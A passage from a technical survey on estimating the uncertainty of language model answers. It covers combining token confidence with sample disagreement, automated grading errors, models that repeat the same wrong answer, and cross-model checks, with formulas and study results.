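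The contradiction test wasn't always the best way to compare answers either. On the common-sense questions, a simple measure of shared words reached 0.857.

### Multiplying the signals

CoCoA, the method of Vashurin and colleagues, multiplies an answer's own uncertainty by its average dissimilarity to the samples. If $u(y)$ is the uncertainty of answer $y$ and $s(y, y_i)$ is its similarity to sample $i$, from 0 to 1, the score is

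$$U(y) = u(y) \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - s(y, y_i)\bigr)$$

The uncertainty $u$ comes from token probabilities. It can be one minus the probability of the whole text, the negative logarithm of that probability, or an average per token.

Vashurin and colleagues justify the product with *minimum Bayes risk*, a rule for choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss. Let $r(y, y')$ be the loss from giving answer $y$ when $y'$ is right. The truth is unknown, so the rule uses the model's own probabilities instead:

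$$R(y) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, r(y, y')$$

If the loss is 1 whenever the two texts differ, the risk is $1 - p(y \mid x)$, which turns a token confidence score into an uncertainty. If the loss is $1 - s(y, y')$, the risk is the average dissimilarity. CoCoA's loss is $u(y)\,(1 - s(y, y'))$. Since $u(y)$ doesn't depend on $y'$, it moves outside the sum, making the risk $u(y)$ times the average dissimilarity.

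This derivation doesn't show that a product is better than a sum, because a loss of $u(y) + 1 - s(y, y')$ would give a sum just as easily. Vashurin and colleagues report experiments in which the product did better, but they compared it with an unweighted sum. In that sum, the first term can outweigh the second, because the negative logarithm of a long text's probability can be far above 1, while dissimilarity can't exceed 1. The product avoids this problem, since multiplying $u$ by a constant doesn't change the order of the answers.

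Using the model's probabilities in place of the truth can also hide errors. If every sample repeats the same wrong answer, the average dissimilarity is zero, and so is the estimated risk.

### When the sum and the product disagree

Four invented answers about the railway bridge show the difference. Three come from the earlier example of sorting answers into cells. The fourth gives the bridge's length, and two of five samples conflict with it. To keep the comparison simple, both formulas use the same confidence score, and the sum is turned into an uncertainty, $1 - C$.

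| Answer | Uncertainty $u$ | Disagreement | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work began in 1958 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.064 |
| It is 240 metres long | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| It closed because of flood damage | 0.38 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Harker & Sons built it | 0.03 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The sum ranks the year as the most doubtful answer, while the product ranks the length first. If one answer is more doubtful than another on both signals, both formulas rank it higher. When the signals conflict, the sum always counts 0.1 more disagreement as much as 0.23 less confidence, while the product depends on ratios. The length has half the disagreement of the year but five times the uncertainty, so its product is 2.5 times as high.

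The product is high only when the model has low confidence in an answer and the samples disagree with it. The year gets a low score even though four of its five samples conflict with it, so the product is a poor choice for finding contradictions in answers the model is confident about.

### How much the product gains

Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B, which are not trained to follow instructions. They measured the prediction rejection ratio (higher is better), counting only the first half of rejections. The table averages their results over the three models.

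| Score | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.406 | 0.339 | 0.068 |
| Probability of the whole text | 0.453 | 0.379 | 0.272 |
| Average similarity to samples | 0.467 | 0.410 | 0.100 |
| Product (CoCoA) | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.322 |

The product beat the better of its two components by about 0.10 on translation but only 0.02 on questions. The benefit also depends on the choice of $u$. When the researchers scored the most probable of several samples instead of the answer built by choosing the most probable token at each step, multiplying by the uncertainty of the whole text gave worse results on questions than similarity alone for all three models. Multiplying by the average uncertainty per token gave better results.

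The similarity scores came from a model trained to rate closeness in meaning, which can give contradictory sentences a high score. For Mistral, an entailment model did better on all four question sets when $u$ was based on the whole text, although it did worse on translation. Comparing all the samples with each other gave weaker results than comparing them with the answer being scored.

Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence, text probability, sample agreement and CoCoA on one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They used 310 to 500 questions per set for most scores and up to 994 for stated confidence. CoCoA used ten samples per question.

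| Questions | Stated confidence, AUROC | Text probability, AUROC | CoCoA, AUROC | Text probability, calibration error | CoCoA, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.646 | 0.673 | 0.687 | 0.203 | 0.160 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.573 | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.147 | 0.167 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 | 0.838 | 0.786 | 0.104 | 0.081 |

Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall. For ranking answers, however, its ten extra samples raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over text probability and lowered it by 0.052 on mathematics. Agreement alone reached 0.758 on SQuAD and 0.793 on TriviaQA, but these figures aren't directly comparable because they come from a different set of answers. On TriviaQA, those answers were right 51% of the time, compared with 61% for the others.

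CoCoA's lower calibration error on three of the sets is also hard to interpret, because the confidence assigned to an answer depends on the other questions in the test set. To turn the scores into confidences between 0 and 1, the researchers rescaled them using the lowest value and the 98th percentile in each set.

### Letting the model choose between its answers

A formula can detect that two answers conflict, but it can't determine which is more plausible. In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) use the model's own knowledge to judge plausibility. They sample several answers, group the compatible ones with an entailment model, and turn the groups into a multiple-choice question. If the question is where the Eiffel Tower is, the options might be Paris, Rome, Berlin and "None of the above". The confidence in an answer is the probability the model assigns to the letter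 of its option.

The experiments used seven Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and eight extra samples per question. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models.

| Version | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.924–0.940 | 0.821–0.853 |
| Every sample as a separate option | 0.874–0.914 | 0.741–0.787 |
| No rival answers, which amounts to P(True) | 0.737–0.890 | 0.609–0.799 |

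Grouping matters because "Paris" and "It's Paris" would otherwise split the probability between two options. The full method beat every baseline, including semantic entropy, on both question sets and on summaries. Its confidence was also more accurate as a probability. For Qwen2.5 32B on TriviaQA, its Brier score was 0.084, compared with 0.117 for P(True) and 0.120 for semantic entropy rescaled to between 0 and 1.

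These results contrast with the 2024 test in *Nature*, where P(True) did worse than semantic entropy even though the prompt listed ten sampled answers. The newer models may be better at judging answers, or choosing between distinct options may be easier than judging an answer true or false. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

The multiple-choice question doesn't include how often the model gave each answer, so an alternative that appeared in one sample looks the same as one that appeared in seven. The method uses sampling only to find alternatives and relies on the model to weigh them. If all the samples agree, the only alternative is "None of the above", and the method reduces to roughly P(True). It also requires token probabilities.

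### Why a fixed average doesn't transfer

In September 2026, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* tested the simplest combination, which averages the model's stated confidence with the share of three further samples that match its answer. The test used 99 TriviaQA questions and two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

| Score | DeepSeek, AUROC | DeepSeek, Brier | Sonnet, AUROC | Sonnet, Brier |
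|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.042 | 0.937 | 0.049 |
| Agreement | 0.765 | 0.057 | 0.790 | 0.148 |
| Average of the two | 0.973 | 0.040 | 0.926 | 0.069 |

Averaging stated confidence with disagreement detected errors slightly better than stated confidence alone for DeepSeek and worse for Sonnet. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet only eight, and the 95% intervals for the change in AUROC included zero for both. The study therefore found no reliable evidence that averaging helps or hurts.

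The Brier scores show why the results differ. Let $B_v$ and $B_s$ be the scores of stated confidence $v$ and agreement $s$, and let $K$ be the mean of $(v - y)(s - y)$, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $K$ is large when both signals miss on the same answers. The Brier score of the average is then

$$B_{\text{avg}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(B_v + B_s + 2K)$$

So averaging improves on stated confidence only if $B_s + 2K < 3B_v$. The published scores give $K = 0.030$ for DeepSeek and $K = 0.039$ for Sonnet. DeepSeek narrowly meets the condition ($0.117 < 0.127$), but Sonnet misses it by a wide margin ($0.227 > 0.147$).

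The same numbers imply that the best weight for stated confidence on these answers would have been about 69% for DeepSeek and 92% for Sonnet. With that weight, adding agreement would have improved Sonnet's Brier score only from 0.0491 to 0.0483. BSDetector's weights, with 70% on agreement, would have worsened it to about 0.094, although BSDetector measures agreement differently.

Part of the problem is probably how the study measured agreement. Two of Sonnet's eight errors had unanimous support, but all eight errors together can account for at most 0.047 of agreement's Brier score of 0.148. The rest comes from correct answers that some samples did not match. The study compared texts by a normalised string match, which also marked some correct answers as wrong, so many of these mismatches may be differences in wording. Comparing answers with an entailment model might have made agreement more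 useful.

The best weights for combining confidence with disagreement depend on the model, and better measurement wouldn't change that. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, compared seven scores on 100 TriviaQA questions, with a person grading the answers. The share of samples that didn't contradict the answer was the best score for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.5B but the worst for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Stated confidence was the best score for Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUROC of 0.92. In the small Qwen2.5 models discussed in the previous section, by contrast, agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence. Choosing the weights therefore requires graded answers from the model being used.

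### Voting with confidence

Combining the signals can also help a model choose a better answer. In ordinary *self-consistency*, the model answers several times and the most common answer wins. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, instead weight each vote by the model's confidence $c_i$ in that sample:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j/T)}$$

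The answer with the highest total weight wins. The constant $T$ works like the sampling temperature, in that lowering it gives the most confident samples a larger share of the vote.

Suppose three samples give 1958 with confidences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and two give 1961 with confidences of 0.8 and 0.9. An ordinary vote picks 1958 by three to two. If the votes are weighted by confidence with $T = 0.5$, 1961 gets 61% of the weight and wins.

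The researchers tested nine Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, from 2 to 123 billion parameters, on four sets of reasoning problems. With P(True) as the confidence score, ten weighted votes were as accurate as 18.6 ordinary votes on average, or 46% fewer votes for the same accuracy. With the same number of samples, weighting improved accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms, because additional ordinary votes help little by that point.

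The best-calibrated confidence score, a yes-or-no rating of the model's own answer, helped least. Its calibration error was 0.005 after rescaling, but it saved only 10%. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. Scores of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one would be perfectly calibrated, but they couldn't affect a vote because all the answers to one question would get the same weight.

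They therefore measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong answer to the *same* question. It did so 52% of the time with the yes-or-no rating and 62% of the time with P(True). A score can have a high AUROC across questions and still do poorly on this test, because identifying hard questions also raises AUROC.

Hobelsberger and colleagues tried a related method that divides the total stated confidence of the samples giving the majority answer by the total for all samples. On GSM8K, this raised AUROC from 0.548 to between 0.736 and 0.775. The improvement came mostly from agreement, because the model's average stated confidence there was 99%, and when every sample has nearly the same confidence, the formula gives roughly the majority answer's share of the samples. On TriviaQA, where stated confidence varied more, the formula did slightly worse than a single stated confidence.

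### What a combined number hides

Two answers can get the same combined score for opposite reasons. Suppose a model states 97% confidence in an answer that only one of three samples supports, and 30% confidence in another that all three support. A simple average of the stated confidence and the fraction of supporting samples gives both answers a score of 0.65.

The two answers need different responses. For the first, the software can show the user the competing versions, ask what the question means, or take a vote. None of these would help with the second, because it has no competing versions. It needs a check against an outside source or, as the next section discusses, another model. The low confidence could also be a false alarm.

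Multiplying the two uncertainties can hide both problems. In this example, the products are 0.03 × 0.67 = 0.02 and 0.70 × 0 = 0, so both answers look safe. For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest taking the larger of the two uncertainties, which would flag both answers, at 0.67 and 0.70. This rule rejects more correct answers and doesn't show which score triggered the flag. Keeping the two scores separate shows this without extra computation.

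### The cost of sampling

BSDetector queries the model eight times for each question: once for the original answer, five times for samples and twice for self-assessments. Doubling the samples to ten raised its AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.01 on the two mathematics sets and 0.03 on common-sense questions, but slightly lowered it on TriviaQA. Chen and Mueller also used BSDetector to pick the best of five answers, which took ten times as much computation as a single answer. Accuracy rose from 47% to 69% on GSM8K but only from 73.5% to 76% on TriviaQA.

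Self-assessment takes much less computation than sampling when answers include long reasoning. In the voting experiments, asking for confidence added about 20 tokens to responses that were typically hundreds of tokens long. Cao and colleagues use a multiple-choice question that needs only one generated token, and they report that two extra samples were enough to compete with methods that used up to sixteen.

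Sampling can also be done during training instead of at answer time. Vashurin and colleagues trained a small network to use the model's hidden states to predict how much an answer differs, on average, from other sampled answers, much like the semantic entropy probes described earlier. Multiplying this prediction by the uncertainty of the text gave a mean rejection ratio of 0.481 on questions, compared with 0.490 when real samples were used.

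### Errors by automated graders

All these comparisons depend on labels that mark each answer right or wrong, and the labels usually come from software. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 used automated graders. Only 14 of those 61 checked the grader against human judgments.

Even random grading mistakes affect the best scores most. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that are actually wrong, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that are actually right. If the mistakes are unrelated to the score, a true AUROC of $A$ appears as

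$$A' = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)(A - 0.5)$$

If 10% of the answers in each group are mislabeled, an AUROC of 0.92 falls to 0.84, and one of 0.69 falls to 0.65. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order.

Grading mistakes can change the ranking of the scores if the mistakes are related to a score. For example, a grader that requires an exact match tends to reject long answers, which also tend to have a low text probability. Its mistakes then make text probability look better than it is. Ilia and Aziz tested seven scores for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA. By human grades, the share of non-contradicting samples ranked first and entropy without grouping by meaning ranked last. Under the least accurate graders, the share of non-contradicting samples had an average rank of 6.3, and entropy had an average rank of 1.3.

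Even the graders that agreed best with the human labels distorted the results, lowering the AUROC of stated confidence by an average of 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA. That drop is much larger than most of the gains that Hobelsberger and colleagues found from combining signals, so a small lead for a combined score is weak evidence without human checks.

Some of the studies checked their automated grading. Chen and Mueller verified the TriviaQA answers by hand and found that GPT-4 graded only 84% of them correctly. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence* re-examined every answer its software had marked wrong, which raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 91%. The audit didn't cover answers marked right, so it couldn't find wrong answers that the software had accepted.

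Ilia and Aziz found that about 100 hand-graded answers per model were enough to tell good graders from bad ones. They recommend using the same answers to check whether the grader ranks the uncertainty scores as a person would, because graders with similar accuracy produced quite different rankings.

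## What if the model gives the same wrong answer every time?

In the invented railway bridge example, every sampled answer wrongly names Harker & Sons as the builder. No measure of disagreement can flag this error, because the samples don't disagree. Semantic entropy, the pairwise conflict rate and the graph measures all give this wrong answer the same score as a correct answer that the model repeats every time. A different formula or a better entailment model wouldn't help, and more samples help only if the model sometimes gives another answer.

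Repeated errors put a ceiling on how well any such measure can do. Let $r$ be the share of wrong answers whose samples all agree, and $u$ the same share for correct answers. When a unanimous wrong answer meets a unanimous correct one, they tie. When it meets a correct answer whose samples vary, the wrong answer gets the better score. Even if the measure orders every other pair correctly,

$$\text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - r\left(1 - \frac{u}{2}\right)$$

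If 90% of correct answers are unanimous, the ceiling is 0.89 when a fifth of wrong answers are also unanimous and 0.73 when half are. In the tests by Pawar and colleagues described earlier, at least 39% of wrong answers on every kind of task were unanimous, which would put the ceiling at 0.79 or lower with the same 90%.

### Repeated errors in larger models

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted repeated errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each question from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of school science questions, they took the answer built from the most probable tokens and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as repeated if all 16 answers entailed each other, and as varying otherwise.

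Larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors.

Two features of the study may inflate the count. The temperature is low, so less likely answers seldom appear. If a model gives an alternative answer with probability 0.1 at temperature 1, and a single token decides between the two answers, the probability at temperature 0.5 is only 0.012. Fifteen samples then miss the alternative 83% of the time, compared with 21% at temperature 1. Mistakes in the reference answers could also inflate the count. If the reference is wrong, a model that keeps giving the right answer appears to repeat an error, and such cases wouldn't disappear as models improve. Tan and colleagues checked 300 grades by hand and disagreed with one, but they don't report checking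 the reference answers.

### What the detectors missed

The researchers then built two test sets for each of four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Mistral 12B). Both sets had the same number of correct answers, but the errors in one were all varying and the errors in the other were all repeated. The last column of the table gives the range over all four models and both question sets.

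| Detector | Varying errors, Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ | Repeated errors, same model and questions | Repeated errors, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Mean token log-probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75–0.86 |

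The 0.46 for semantic entropy follows partly from how the researchers chose the answers. They selected errors whose samples all entailed each other, and semantic entropy begins with nearly the same test. With only repeated errors in the set, $r$ is 1 and the AUROC equals $u/2$, which can't exceed 0.5. A value of 0.46 would simply mean that 92% of the correct answers were unanimous. (Two of the eight values were slightly above 0.5, so the entropy can't have used exactly the same samples, grouping and formula as the selection.)

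The selection also raises the 0.88, because that set leaves out the errors that semantic entropy can't detect. For a set with both kinds of error, the AUROC is roughly the average of the two figures, weighted by each kind's share of the errors. It would be 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were repeated and 0.67 if half were.

The other rows are more informative because the selection didn't use those scores. Token confidence, P(True) and the probes all did worse on repeated errors, so these errors resemble correct answers in other ways besides being repeated. Darshan and colleagues found the same for diffusion models. But the probes still scored well above 0.5, so the hidden states contain some information about whether a repeated answer is right.

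### High agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses data from a much larger test, in which 53 students in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 265,000 samples in all. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Ding measures agreement as the share of the 50 samples that give the most common answer.

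The table covers GPQA. The last column follows from the other figures and each model's overall error rate.

| Model | Results with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong among these | Majority wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% |

For every model, high agreement among sampled answers was only weak evidence that the majority answer was correct. The largest model gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini, so its consistency was a weaker indicator of correctness. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct was only 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, and at most 0.59 for any model and question set.

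Chance can't explain most of these errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong with high agreement for every student who ran them, even though the students wrote their own prompts. Ding notes that a few questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. Some of the agreement was on an option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of them.

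Nobody recorded the exact model versions the students used. Ding repeated part of the test with known versions and again found higher agreement for GPT-4.1 at the same accuracy.

A small test of newer models, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions, had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 had at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus answered only 58% of the questions correctly, which is low for a 2026 model on this benchmark, so the set-up or the answer key may account for some of the errors.

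Agreement among samples doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, but it can still be the best signal available. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small Apple model that runs on the user's device. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC 0.19 higher than the best single-answer signal on TriviaQA and 0.11 higher on GSM8K.

### When answer frequencies match accuracy

If a model's answer frequencies were calibrated, it would rarely give the same wrong answer every time, because answers that appear in 99% of samples would be right 99% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) explains why some models are close to calibrated and what disrupts their calibration.

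Their explanation starts with *base models*, which have learned only to predict text. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual text. Suppose a base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability to 0.6 and scaling up the other answers would reduce the loss by

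$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} = 0.023$$

per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that answer frequencies are perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind reduces the loss. They then argue, without a full proof, that training finds all such improvements that are easy to learn. This one is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with its favourite answer.

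If the argument is right, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. The researchers tested this in more than 650 experiments with Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama-family models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and compared the share of samples that gave the most common meaning with how often that meaning was right. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered in a word or a sentence, and even models with under a billion parameters did well.

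Training a model to be a useful assistant often broke this calibration, usually by making the model overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base version and one trained on example answers were better calibrated than one further trained by *direct preference optimisation*, which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in a pair. The two better-calibrated versions were both trained with cross-entropy loss.

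Training a model for reward can turn varying errors into repeated ones. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and these rates match each answer's chance of being right. If a right answer scores one point, the model averages 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points. It would average 0.60 if it always gave the more likely answer. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving that answer every time, including on the 40% of such questions where it is wrong.

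Calibration also depends on the set of questions. A model can be calibrated on trivia questions as a whole and still be wrong almost every time on those about popular misconceptions.

### Reasoning makes errors coincide

Step-by-step reasoning also disrupts calibration, because a model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident on mathematics. On the easier problems, the most common answer was nearly always right but had only a slim majority.

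Models trained to reason can behave differently. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3 8B and 32B, which have a switch that turns reasoning on or off without changing the model. Each version answered every problem eight times. To measure how often wrong answers coincide, Althoubi used a *collision index*. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

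$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If work on the bridge began in 1961, five of the ten answers are wrong, with three giving 1958 and two giving 1964. The index is therefore (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.40.

Turning reasoning on raised the average index in all ten combinations of model size and question set. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 8B model's index rose from 0.38 to 0.51, and the number of different answers fell from 522 to 339. The index also rose when the comparison was limited to problems on which both versions made at least two errors, in all nine combinations that had enough of these problems. This limit matters because a model makes fewer errors with reasoning on, so its remaining errors might come from different problems.

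Reasoning also made this issue less frequent, because it reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right from 37% to 14%. Overall, agreement became only slightly worse at detecting errors. On MATH-500, its AUROC for the 8B model was 0.952 without reasoning and 0.918 with it.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Any confident answer to a question with no known answer is a mistake. Chauhan tested different kinds of scores on 500 such questions from the SelfAware set, and none did much better than guessing. The table gives the AUROC of the best score of each kind.

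| Model | Consistency | Token | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.587 | 0.502 | 0.578 |
| GPT-4o | 0.499 | 0.483 | 0.528 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.528 |

P(True) did worst for GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 0.331, which means GPT-4o tended to rate its unhedged answers as more likely to be true than its hedged ones. Weighted combinations of the scores didn't help, with AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.61. Chauhan says this is because the models confidently repeat invented answers and the judges don't know the right answers either.

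The grading offers another possible explanation. A program marked an answer as correct if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "no definitive answer", and as wrong otherwise. "People disagree about this" contains none of the phrases, but it may be a good reply to an unanswerable question. The 88% to 93% of answers marked wrong therefore probably include some sensible ones, and the test measures how well scores detect certain hedges. The results also don't establish that GPT-4o and Gemini repeated their answers, as explained in the earlier discussion of DECK's cells.

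Chauhan also checked whether Llama's hidden states contained signs of error that the scores missed. A probe trained to recognise correct answers on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.72 there. On the unanswerable questions, the AUROC was 0.63 at layer 8, 0.47 at layer 16, 0.61 at layer 24 and 0.43 at layer 32, the model's last. After a correction for testing four layers, only the layer 8 result was distinguishable from chance. That signal is weak, and the evidence for it is also weak because only 36 of the answers counted as correct.

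### Looking for traces inside the model

Probes seem to do better on misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong, such as what the capital of Australia is. Across 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97. They far outperformed P(True) and semantic entropy on these questions but only matched them on ordinary ones.

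However, the models in this test read answers that came with the question set instead of writing their own. A probe that recognises a false statement in someone else's text might still miss an error that the model tends to make. Probes trained on one question set also did about as badly as guessing on others (0.39 to 0.66), though training on several sets raised the scores to 0.73 to 0.91.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, avoid training a probe by using the scores that a model computes for each token before it turns them into probabilities. That step discards the overall size of the scores. If the two leading candidates score 12 and 8, or 4 and 0, the first gets the same probability of 0.98 relative to the second. Ma and colleagues suggest that higher scores indicate a subject the model has learned well. For a group $\mathcal{C}$ of answers with the same meaning, out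 of $n$ samples, their uncertainty is

$$U = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t}$$

where $z_{i,t}$ is the score of token $t$ in answer $i$ and $T_i$ is the answer's length. Two unanimous answers can have different values of $U$, although their semantic entropy is zero.

The researchers tested this method on English trivia and Chinese factual questions whose sampled answers all had the same meaning. In some datasets, nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. The method's AUROC was 0.62 and 0.67 for Qwen3 8B, and 0.59 and 0.66 for ERNIE 21B, a model from Baidu. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.50 because it gives every unanimous answer the same score. Any informative score would beat that. The study didn't test token confidence, which reached up to 0.63 on the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues collected, so it hasn't shown that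 the raw scores contain more useful information than the probabilities.

### Checking with another model

The main way to address repeated errors is to use a different model, which may not have learned the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeatedly gave only 9.6% of the wrong answers that Qwen2.5 14B repeatedly gave.

This figure is probably lower than the true rate at which the two models share a mistake, because it leaves out questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer in most samples but not all. Llama is also five times as large as the other model, so it should make fewer errors of any kind.

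The researchers used this difference to build a *cross-model probe*. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer, without writing anything. One probe uses the first model's hidden states to produce an error score $s^{M}$, and another uses the verifier's hidden states to produce $s^{V}$. The combined score is

$$(1-\lambda)\,s^{M} + \lambda\, s^{V}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, chosen on separate questions. Training requires graded answers, but each new answer needs only one pass through the verifier. The table shows the AUROC for repeated errors by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, where the model's own probe reached 0.825.

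| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Combined | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

When the verifier is small, the gain comes from combining signals from two models, and it is larger if the verifier is from another family. A large verifier's probe does almost as well alone as the combination does, so the gain comes mostly from using a better model. A company with access to that larger model might prefer to have it answer the question instead.

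### Adding disagreement between models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the answers themselves, which works even when a company keeps its model's internals private. They draw $n$ answers $r_k$ from the model under test and $n$ answers $r^{(i)}_j$ from each of $m$ models. With $s$ for the similarity of two answers, from 0 to 1, the model's disagreement with itself is

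$$AU = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j)$$

and its average disagreement with the set of models is

$$TU = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s\bigl(r_k, r^{(i)}_j\bigr)$$

They call $AU$ aleatoric uncertainty, define epistemic uncertainty as the gap $EU = TU - AU$, and recommend $AU + EU$ as the total. $AU$ cancels out, so this sum equals $TU$. The final score therefore contains only the comparison between models, although the method is usually described as adding cross-model disagreement to self-consistency.

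The model always gives Harker & Sons as the builder of the railway bridge, so $AU$ is 0. If three of four other models give a different firm, $TU$ is 0.75, a clear warning. Now suppose the other models always give 1961 as the year work began. The model's own probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 result in an $AU$ of 0.655 and a $TU$ of 0.60, so $EU$ is −0.055. A negative $EU$ makes little sense as an amount of missing knowledge, but $TU$ is still a sensible warning.

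The experiments covered ten tasks and five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies. To keep the total number of samples equal, the researchers compared ten samples from one model with two from each of the five. $TU$ had a higher average AUROC than $AU$ on every task, with gains of 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and 0.13 on translation from German. With larger models on SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

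The gap $EU$ was most useful when a model's sampled answers agreed with each other. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest $AU$, wrong answers had a clearly higher $EU$ than right ones. Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that using models from different companies worked better than more complex approaches.

The method does worse on prompts with many good answers, such as requests for a summary, because models can differ without any being wrong. Gains were also small on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to varied correct answers, but shared misconceptions are another likely cause, since TruthfulQA's questions were chosen to elicit them.

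### Measuring a second model's surprise

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, need neither graded answers nor new text from the second model. The second model reads the question and the answer and computes how probable it finds each token. *Cross-model perplexity* is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities:

$$CMP = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_v\bigl(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}\bigr)\right)$$

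If an answer has two tokens and the second model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the score is 10. If it gives each token a probability of 0.97, the score is 1.03. *Cross-model entropy* instead averages how spread out the second model's predictions are at each token.

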